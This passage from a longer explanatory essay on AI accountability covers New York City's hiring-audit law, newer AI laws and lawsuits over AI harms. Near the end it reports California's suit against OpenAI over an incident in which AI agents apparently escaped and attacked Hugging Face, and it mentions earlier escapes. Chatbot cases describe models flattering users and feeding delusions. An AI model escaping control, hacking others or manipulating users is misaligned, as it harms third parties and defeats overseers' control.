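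- a reader of the result, who may be a regulator, the public or the person affected
- a penalty for ignoring the duty

Each part of such a law can fail. A company may argue that its product isn't covered, or comply in a way that reveals little. The report's intended readers may never find it, or may have no power to act on it. The penalty may cost less than complying, or nobody may impose it. One of these failures can be enough to make the law ineffective, since even a heavy fine won't deter a company that can declare itself exempt.

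### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers and state auditors have since examined all four of its parts.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion in screening people for jobs or promotions. The city's rules define this narrowly, so the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If a supermarket chain says its recruiters give the score and the applicant's experience equal weight, the law doesn't apply.

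A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the software every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. The auditor can't be someone who helped build or use the software, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software, though a notice on its website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately.

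The audit's main result is the impact ratio. If the software passes 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.24, and the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.60. The federal guidelines set a warning line of 0.8, known as the "four-fifths rule", and the software would have to pass 32 of the 100 women to reach it.

Some software scores applicants without selecting anyone. For these products, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference in who gets chosen. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

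The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women, but not for age or disability. The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In one of the city's hypothetical examples, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. A ratio that one person can change this much is a poor basis for judgement, but leaving out such ratios means that the smallest groups may never appear in an audit.

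Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In another of the city's examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Local Law 144 would allow an employer to publish that result and keep using the tool. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's guidance does not require employers to act on an audit's results.

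Ordinary discrimination law still applies. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its Human Rights Law that a practice can be illegal because of its effect on a group, even if nobody meant to discriminate. A published ratio of 0.33 could therefore help a rejected applicant sue, which gives employers a reason not to publish it.

### What the audits revealed

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, acting like job seekers and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

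The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, since they may not have used such software or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of employer, such as supermarkets.

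The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many products on the market fall below that threshold and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report that contained ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. A cautious lawyer might well advise a client not to publish a bad audit, so the good results are probably due in part to selective publication.

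*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit its six researchers could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Two of the researchers worked for the ACLU, which campaigns on the subject.

The two studies counted different things, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one. A full audit like the one in the city's example contains 23 ratios. If 2 or 3 percent of all ratios were low and spread at random, between 37 and 50 percent of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. The figure of 53 percent therefore doesn't show that half of all hiring software discriminates. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a selection rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The others showed no clear pattern.

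Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. Suppose the software selects half of the men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.90. Another 40 applicants do not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the software rejected them, women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 140, or 32 percent, and the ratio would be 0.64. If it selected all 40, the rate would be 85 ÷ 140, or 61 percent, and the ratio would be 1.21.

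In the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure falls to 28 percent under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

Some audits revealed almost nothing. When an employer has too little data from real applicants, the auditor may use "test data" instead, and some auditors used scores from a random-number generator. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that audits differ so much because the city's rules largely leave it to the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

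The reports were of little use to job seekers either. Wright's students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often found nothing. None of the 13 distinct reports gave applicants enough information to decide whether to apply.

### Enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. This works badly because applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know exists. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

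The department had also reviewed the audits that 32 companies posted and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

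The department has changed considerably since then. Mayor Mamdani's commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans for 71 new positions and a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In September 2026 the department won a $131.5 million settlement from DoorDash. That case was about delivery workers' pay, so it shows only that the department can now take on a large company.

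On 20 October the department also proposed a rule that would stop companies from avoiding liability under the city's consumer-protection laws by claiming that technology caused the violation. Nissenbaum called this excuse "blaming the computer".

Local Law 144 may also have had effects that don't appear in any audit. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported similar caution elsewhere. Nobody has shown whether hiring became fairer. Researchers could compare the hiring records of employers in New York City and nearby New Jersey before and after July 2023, but they would need data that companies rarely share.

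### Newer laws

The table compares newer laws by the same four parts. In it, "frontier developer" means a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Reader | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Software that materially influences decisions on jobs, housing and similar matters | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | Person affected | Action by attorney general, after 60 days to fix curable violations | Due in January 2027, enforcement stayed |
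| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Listed uses, including hiring | Manage risks, test, document | National regulators | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Models trained with over 10^25 operations | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Public and state officials | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
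| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Similar to SB 53 | Public and state officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Due in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Similar to SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit for the largest | Public and state officials | Reportedly $3 million | Mostly due in January 2027, audits in 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | None, since participation is voluntary | Assessment by a verification organisation | Not fixed by the trigger | None for staying out | Due in January 2027 |

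Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 went further than Local Law 144, covering "high-risk" systems in several fields and requiring companies to conduct impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state replaced it a few weeks before its postponed start in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

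The remaining duties mostly concern individuals. According to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), an employer that turns someone down must give them a plain-language explanation of the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. On request, it must let the person correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. But a federal court has suspended enforcement until it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The ruling is due within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules.

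Under Colorado's law, the supermarket applicant could learn that the software penalised her career gap, but not whether it rejects more women than men. She could find that out under New York City's law, though she still wouldn't learn why it rejected her.

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a high-risk system on the company that develops it, which has the data and the code, rather than on the employer that uses it. The Act also leaves less room for interpretation about when its duties apply. Hiring software is on its list of high-risk uses, and a developer can claim an exemption for a listed system that only performs a minor task, but not if the system profiles people. However, developers of hiring software mostly assess their own compliance.

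These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The rules for the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

California's SB 53, which created the whistleblower protections that OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees had wanted, became the template for laws in New York and Illinois. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws rely on what developers report about themselves.

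Illinois adds a requirement that the largest developers hire an independent auditor every year to assess their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit should reveal whether a company ignores its own safety plan. But the company writes that plan, so an auditor may find that it has fully complied with a weak one. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do in New York City.

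Two California laws signed in 2026 address the quality of auditors. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems and models. The framework is voluntary, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. A developer that expects to fail an assessment can therefore decline to take part, much as employers can avoid Local Law 144 by deciding that it doesn't cover them.

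### Present harm and catastrophe

Local Law 144, Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules meet demands of the accountability movement, because they apply to decisions about jobs, housing or benefits. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 mainly meet demands of people worried about catastrophe. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* quotes the sponsor of SB 315, the Illinois law, presenting it as a safeguard against a "preventable catastrophe". A company could obey all three of these laws and still sell hiring software that rejects most women. SB 813 and AB 1405 could serve both causes, since the same auditors might test a model for bias and for whether it helps with cyberattacks.

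In 2026 the laws about catastrophe did much better than those about present harms. Legislators or courts delayed, weakened or suspended Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk rules, while SB 53 took effect on time and Illinois added an audit to that template. A critic could cite this as evidence that fear of extinction distracts legislators from present harms.

A simpler explanation is that laws about hiring and housing have more opponents. They affect every employer and landlord that uses the software, while the frontier laws affect perhaps a dozen companies, some of which already publish safety plans. OpenAI even supported SB 315 (da Costa, *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*), although an industry trade group opposed it.

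The Illinois law does limit action on present harm in one respect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago probably could not adopt its own version of Local Law 144. A separate Illinois law still protects job applicants there, as it has banned discriminatory effects from AI in employment since January 2026.

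### The paperwork objection

Business groups complain that such laws produce documents that nobody reads, at a cost only large companies can afford. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry expected Colorado's 2024 act to drive companies out of the state. Nobody can check this prediction, because the act never took effect.

New York City's experience supports the first half of the complaint. Employers published hard-to-find reports, some based on random numbers, and the city hardly checked them. But without Local Law 144, outsiders would know even less about hiring software. The city requires employers to disclose how many applicants' demographics are unknown, and without that requirement, the researchers who criticise the audits could not have shown how much demographic data was missing.

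The burden on small companies depends on what triggers a law's requirements. The revenue threshold in the frontier laws spares start-ups the heaviest duties. Local Law 144 has no exemption for small employers, but it lets several employers share an audit of the same product. An employer that already uses the product must contribute its own data. Sharing an audit saves money but makes the results less useful, because they may show almost nothing about how one employer uses the software. A supermarket that interviews the top 5 percent of applicants may have very different results from one that interviews half of them.

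Small changes could make some of the paperwork more useful. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcement agency in a standard, machine-readable format, and the agency to publish them all in one place. They also want employers to be required to keep old audits available, because some employers now replace last year's report with this year's at the same web address. They would also extend the audits to more groups.

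These changes wouldn't help with employers that claim to be exempt. A legislature could require every large employer to state publicly whether it uses software to score, rank or reject applicants, and if so, why it thinks the audit rule does not apply. Inspectors could then check a sample of the statements. The legislature could also require vendors to pay for one thorough test of each product, so that employers would report only the results of their own cut-off scores. This would spare small employers most of the expense, but a city may be unable to impose such a requirement because many vendors are based outside its jurisdiction.

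### The objection that audits legitimise harmful products

People who want to refuse some AI systems altogether make the opposite objection, fearing that yearly testing gives such systems a respectability they don't deserve. Vertesi and colleagues, who called regulation a decoy, share this fear.

The published audits provide some evidence for this. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any biases, though no audit of this kind could establish that.

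Only 18 of 391 employers posted an audit, which suggests that few see audits as good advertising. Employers seem to regard them mainly as a legal risk. Vendors have more to gain from a favourable report, but nobody has measured whether one helps them sell.

Lawmakers can also combine bans with audits. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Omnibus added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. For systems that remain legal, lawmakers could forbid companies from advertising a bias audit as proof of fairness.

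A more demanding reform would attach consequences to a bad audit result. Under New York State's discrimination law, an employer whose hiring tool disadvantages a protected group must show that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory method would serve the purpose. At present, the employer usually has to show this only if an applicant brings a case. A city or state could require it whenever an audit finds a ratio below 0.8.

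A law that attached consequences to an audit's ratio would give audits more force, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to pick favourable data or hide a bad report. An auditor who can choose the time period, the combination of employers and the cut-off score can often move a ratio from 0.78 to 0.81. The law would therefore need inspectors who could demand the original data and repeat the calculation.

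## Lawsuits and enforcement actions

A job applicant in New York City who finds a low impact ratio in a published audit has to go to court if she wants it to have any consequences. Courts come closer than any other forum to meeting Bovens's full definition of accountability. Unlike auditors and journalists, plaintiffs can use the courts to get a company's internal documents, establish what it owes the people it affects, and make it pay when it falls short.

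Lawsuits can give plaintiffs access to records that outside auditors can't get, such as a random sample of private ChatGPT conversations. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, to the publishers and authors suing it over copyright. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts must keep the conversations confidential, so the public will learn only what comes out in court.

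### How a case proceeds

If the supermarket applicant sues the hiring-software vendor in an American federal court, she must have *standing*, meaning that the vendor caused her a concrete injury that the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had used crude name-matching to label 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to others could claim damages for the label. The applicant probably has standing because she lost a chance at a job, but someone who merely suspects that a secret score exists may not.

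A plaintiff suing a software vendor also needs a *legal theory*. No American law forbids unfair software in general, so her lawyer has to fit the complaint into an existing category, such as discrimination, a defective product or deceptive advertising. The vendor will probably file a *motion to dismiss*, arguing that the law gives her no claim even if everything she says is true. The judge doesn't weigh evidence at this point, so a plaintiff who survives the motion has shown only that her theory could work.

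If the case continues, both sides must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a process called *discovery*. Either side can then ask for *summary judgment*, a decision without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. If the case isn't decided that way and the parties don't settle, it goes to a jury.

Fewer than one in a hundred federal civil cases reach a trial. The best-known AI cases seem to follow a similar pattern, in which the judge dismisses the claims early or the company settles after failing to get them dismissed, when it faces discovery, large legal bills and an unpredictable jury.

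| Case | Theory | Furthest stage reached | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Discrimination | Discovery | Hearing on group claims in March 2027 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Defective product | Motion to dismiss, mostly denied | Settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Defective product | Coordination with similar suits | Pending |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Copyright | Summary judgment | $1.5 billion settlement |
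| SyRI case, Netherlands | Human rights | Final judgment | Government lost and did not appeal |

### Discrimination by a software vendor

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday resembles the supermarket applicant's case more closely than any other. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for around a hundred jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

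Workday replied that it only sells software and that its customers do the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin partly agreed. She ruled that Workday is not an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers, and she dismissed the claim that it had discriminated on purpose. But federal discrimination law also covers an employer's "agents". Mobley had alleged that employers left part of the job of choosing and rejecting applicants to Workday's software, and Lin held that this could make Workday their agent. She reasoned that the law would be much weaker if an employer could avoid it by giving a human recruiter's work to a program.

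This addresses the problem of many hands by letting an applicant sue one vendor instead of hundreds of employers, but it settles only who can be sued. Mobley must still prove *disparate impact*, meaning that the software puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing this kind of claim as far as possible, so private plaintiffs now have to bring most of these cases.

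One person's rejections can't show a disparate impact, so Mobley needs a group. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a *collective action* over age discrimination. Unlike a class action, which includes everyone in the group unless they opt out, a collective action includes only people who sign up. More than 15,000 have done so.

In June 2026 Lin let most of an expanded complaint proceed. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that applicants from other states can use California's discrimination law because they allege that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations there. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Lin also kept a claim about "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history, which may screen out people who have been ill or disabled. The supermarket applicant could similarly argue that penalising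 such gaps disadvantages women.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and refuse to certify wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. It also says that customers configure the three disputed features differently, so a court would have to examine each job separately. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued.

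Workday's best argument against causation is that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, so the comparison is too coarse to show that the software made no difference. A better test would check whether older applicants' share of interviews fell after employers turned on a feature. Workday also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and that their expert gave no opinion on causation. The New York City audits had the same problem of missing data, but in this case the rejected applicants have to solve it.

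### Chatbots as products

Families who blame a chatbot for a death have mostly relied on product liability. Under strict product liability, they need to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Software companies have long argued that software is a service, to which strict liability doesn't apply, and that its output is speech, which the First Amendment protects.

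The speech defence has precedent. Two people who used an encyclopaedia to pick wild mushrooms needed liver transplants after eating them, and they sued the book's publisher. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher because product liability covers physical things, not the ideas in a book. The court feared that extending liability to ideas would make authors and publishers afraid to circulate information.

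Megan Garcia's suit was the first important test of these defences for chatbots. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in Florida in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind it, along with the company's founders and its business partner Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also ruled that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* therefore overstates the decision in its title.

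Lawyers still disagree about whether the judge decided that the chatbot was a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The first account is closer to the text of the ruling, but the ruling binds no other court. No appeals court will review it, because the parties settled in January 2026. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* notes that Character.AI and Google did not admit liability or disclose the settlement terms.

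The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, have brought the leading case against OpenAI. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims protect them if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, because a service provider still has to take reasonable care.

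OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argued he had broken terms of service that forbid seeking advice on self-harm, and that his difficulties began years before he used the product. Causation is a serious question in any such case because suicide rarely has one cause. The terms of service are a weaker defence, because a company that knows teenagers in distress use its product can hardly call such use unforeseeable. Relying on those terms is also an example of what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability.

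The San Francisco Superior Court coordinated *Raine* with eleven similar cases in February 2026. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. According to National Law Review, a California judge found in 2023 that Facebook as a whole was more like a service, while a federal judge decided that year to examine each function of a social media platform separately.

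The second approach suits chatbots better, but it leaves the hard question of whether a chatbot's replies count as design or speech. A court can treat endless scrolling as a design choice without looking at the posts, but a chatbot's flattering or dangerous reply is itself a result of how the company trained the model. Age checks, warnings and a rule that ends a conversation in a crisis are clearly design, while a claim that the chatbot should have said something different is much closer to a claim about speech.

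Some of the people harmed never used the product. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The families say that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let both suits continue in April 2026, partly because whether ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and whether it encouraged harm to others are different questions. OpenAI is also asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that the company argues it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information.

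Social media companies are also protected by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post. It applies poorly to chatbots because the company's own model produces the words. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) concludes that AI companies have fewer defences than social media companies did. AI companies still have some ordinary defences. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed claims over gambling addiction because the state's product-liability law requires a physical injury, and many people who blame a chatbot for a delusion have none.

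Legislators can settle whether software is a product faster than judges can. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company withholds relevant evidence, the court may presume that its product was defective. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination, so it would not help someone rejected by hiring software.

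### Copyright and the price of a pirated book

Copyright law has produced the largest payment so far, mainly because Congress set damages for each infringed work. In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup split the case in two.

Alsup ruled that training on the books was *fair use*, an exception that lets people use copyrighted work without permission for certain purposes. He found the use highly "transformative", because the models learned from the books to write something new and did not, as far as the evidence showed, give users copies. He compared the authors' worry about competition to a complaint that schools teach children to write. He also approved of Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million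 copies from pirate libraries and kept them, and he ruled that later using some of them for training didn't excuse the piracy.

The sum that this exposed Anthropic to was enormous. For each infringed work, American law allows a jury to award at least $750 in most cases and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. After removing duplicates and works without a timely copyright registration, the settlement covered about 482,460 works:

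- At the minimum, 482,460 × $750 = about $362 million.
- At the maximum, 482,460 × $150,000 = about $72 billion.
- The settlement was $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about four times the minimum statutory damages and 2 percent of the maximum. The company, then valued at $183 billion, could afford the settlement but could not have survived paying the maximum of $72 billion, so it had a strong reason to avoid a trial. Judge Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. Anthropic promised to destroy the pirated copies, and the settlement gave it no licence for future training.

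The payment was for pirating books, not for training AI on them. Under Alsup's ruling, an AI company that buys one copy of each book would owe the authors nothing. Two days after that ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case but suggested that authors could often win by showing *market dilution*, in which large numbers of AI-written books reduce sales of the authors' own books.

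A third judge, Sidney Stein in New York, may decide next. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September to rule on fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 outside briefs in November. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the price per work in *Bartz*, that would come to about $33.6 billion. This figure is only an illustration, since many of the works may be ineligible for such damages and OpenAI may win.

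These cases help the accountability movement less than their size suggests. Writers have valuable claims because the law gives them a property right in their work and a fixed minimum payment when it is infringed, while someone wrongly flagged for fraud by software usually has neither.

### The Dutch fraud detector

The clearest victory over an automated system came in a European court, though nobody received any money. The case concerned SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. SyRI combined many agencies' records on matters such as work, debts, housing and education, and flagged people as worth investigating. Officials used it in poor neighbourhoods.

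Several civil-rights groups and the largest Dutch trade union federation sued the state over SyRI. Dutch law lets organisations sue to protect the interests they represent, so the plaintiffs didn't have to find a person whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. This mattered because the government did not tell people that SyRI had flagged them. An American court might have dismissed the case for lack of standing.

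On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, ruling that it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it, but held that governments doing so have a special responsibility to balance the benefits fairly against the intrusion. The state had kept SyRI's risk model and indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt. The judges concluded that neither they nor the people affected could check how it worked or whether it discriminated against poor people and immigrants. The government did not appeal.

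When a company keeps its software secret, a lawsuit against it is usually harder to prove. But in the SyRI case in The Hague, the Dutch state lost because it had to justify its intrusion into people's privacy and couldn't do so while keeping the system secret. The ruling didn't prohibit fraud detection software, and a government could try again with better safeguards. The Dutch parliament has since passed a broader law on sharing data between public bodies and private partners, which critics call "Super SyRI".

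### State attorneys general

In the United States, state attorneys general have advantages over private plaintiffs. They can demand documents before they sue, and a user's agreement with a company doesn't bind them. They also don't have to prove that the company injured a particular person. They mostly rely on general consumer-protection laws, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices.

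An early case in Texas shows that states can challenge claims about AI products using older laws that weren't written for AI. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general said the figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures.

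On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The main allegation is that OpenAI told people, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery to make people dependent on the product. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states may now reach different conclusions.

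Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, although a Republican White House is trying to override state AI laws. A freeze on state rules, such as the one in the Great American AI Act, might not stop these suits, because they are based on laws that apply to every business.

California also sued OpenAI, on 16 November, over the attack on Hugging Face. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and created a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blames a company culture that puts growth before safety and dismisses science-fiction accounts of rogue AI. He counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI says he has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

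Bonta has thus adopted the view that negligence was the cause, and discovery may show whether he is right. The outside reports on the attack described what the agents did, but emails and internal warnings could show which employees knew about earlier escapes and what they decided.

Public nuisance is an unpredictable legal theory. California used it to get $305 million from former makers of lead paint in 2019. Two years later, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of products. Bonta's case differs from both because it concerns how OpenAI tested its models rather than the products it sold.

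California seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), but nobody has settled how to count the violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, and $2.5 billion if each of a million Californians who saw a misleading promise counted as one. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalty.

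### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a similar federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Its strongest AI case was against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The agency said the system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers and was more likely to do so in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years and to delete the images and any models built from them.

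The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has less power than its reputation suggests. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act, only for breaking a rule or an earlier order. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting money back for consumers. Its priorities also change with its leadership. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, of helping customers produce fake reviews, and Rytr accepted an order to stop offering its review-writing feature. In December 2025, after a change of administration, the FTC cancelled the order, saying it unduly burdened AI innovation.

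The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has continued to investigate AI companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also conducting a wider investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Such an investigation gives the public no account of what the companies did until it leads to a lawsuit, settlement or report, and it may lead to none of these.

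### Verdicts so far

As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have returned a verdict in a case about harm from a chatbot. A jury in Oakland decided Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May, but that case concerned the company's move away from its non-profit structure. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that the jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late.

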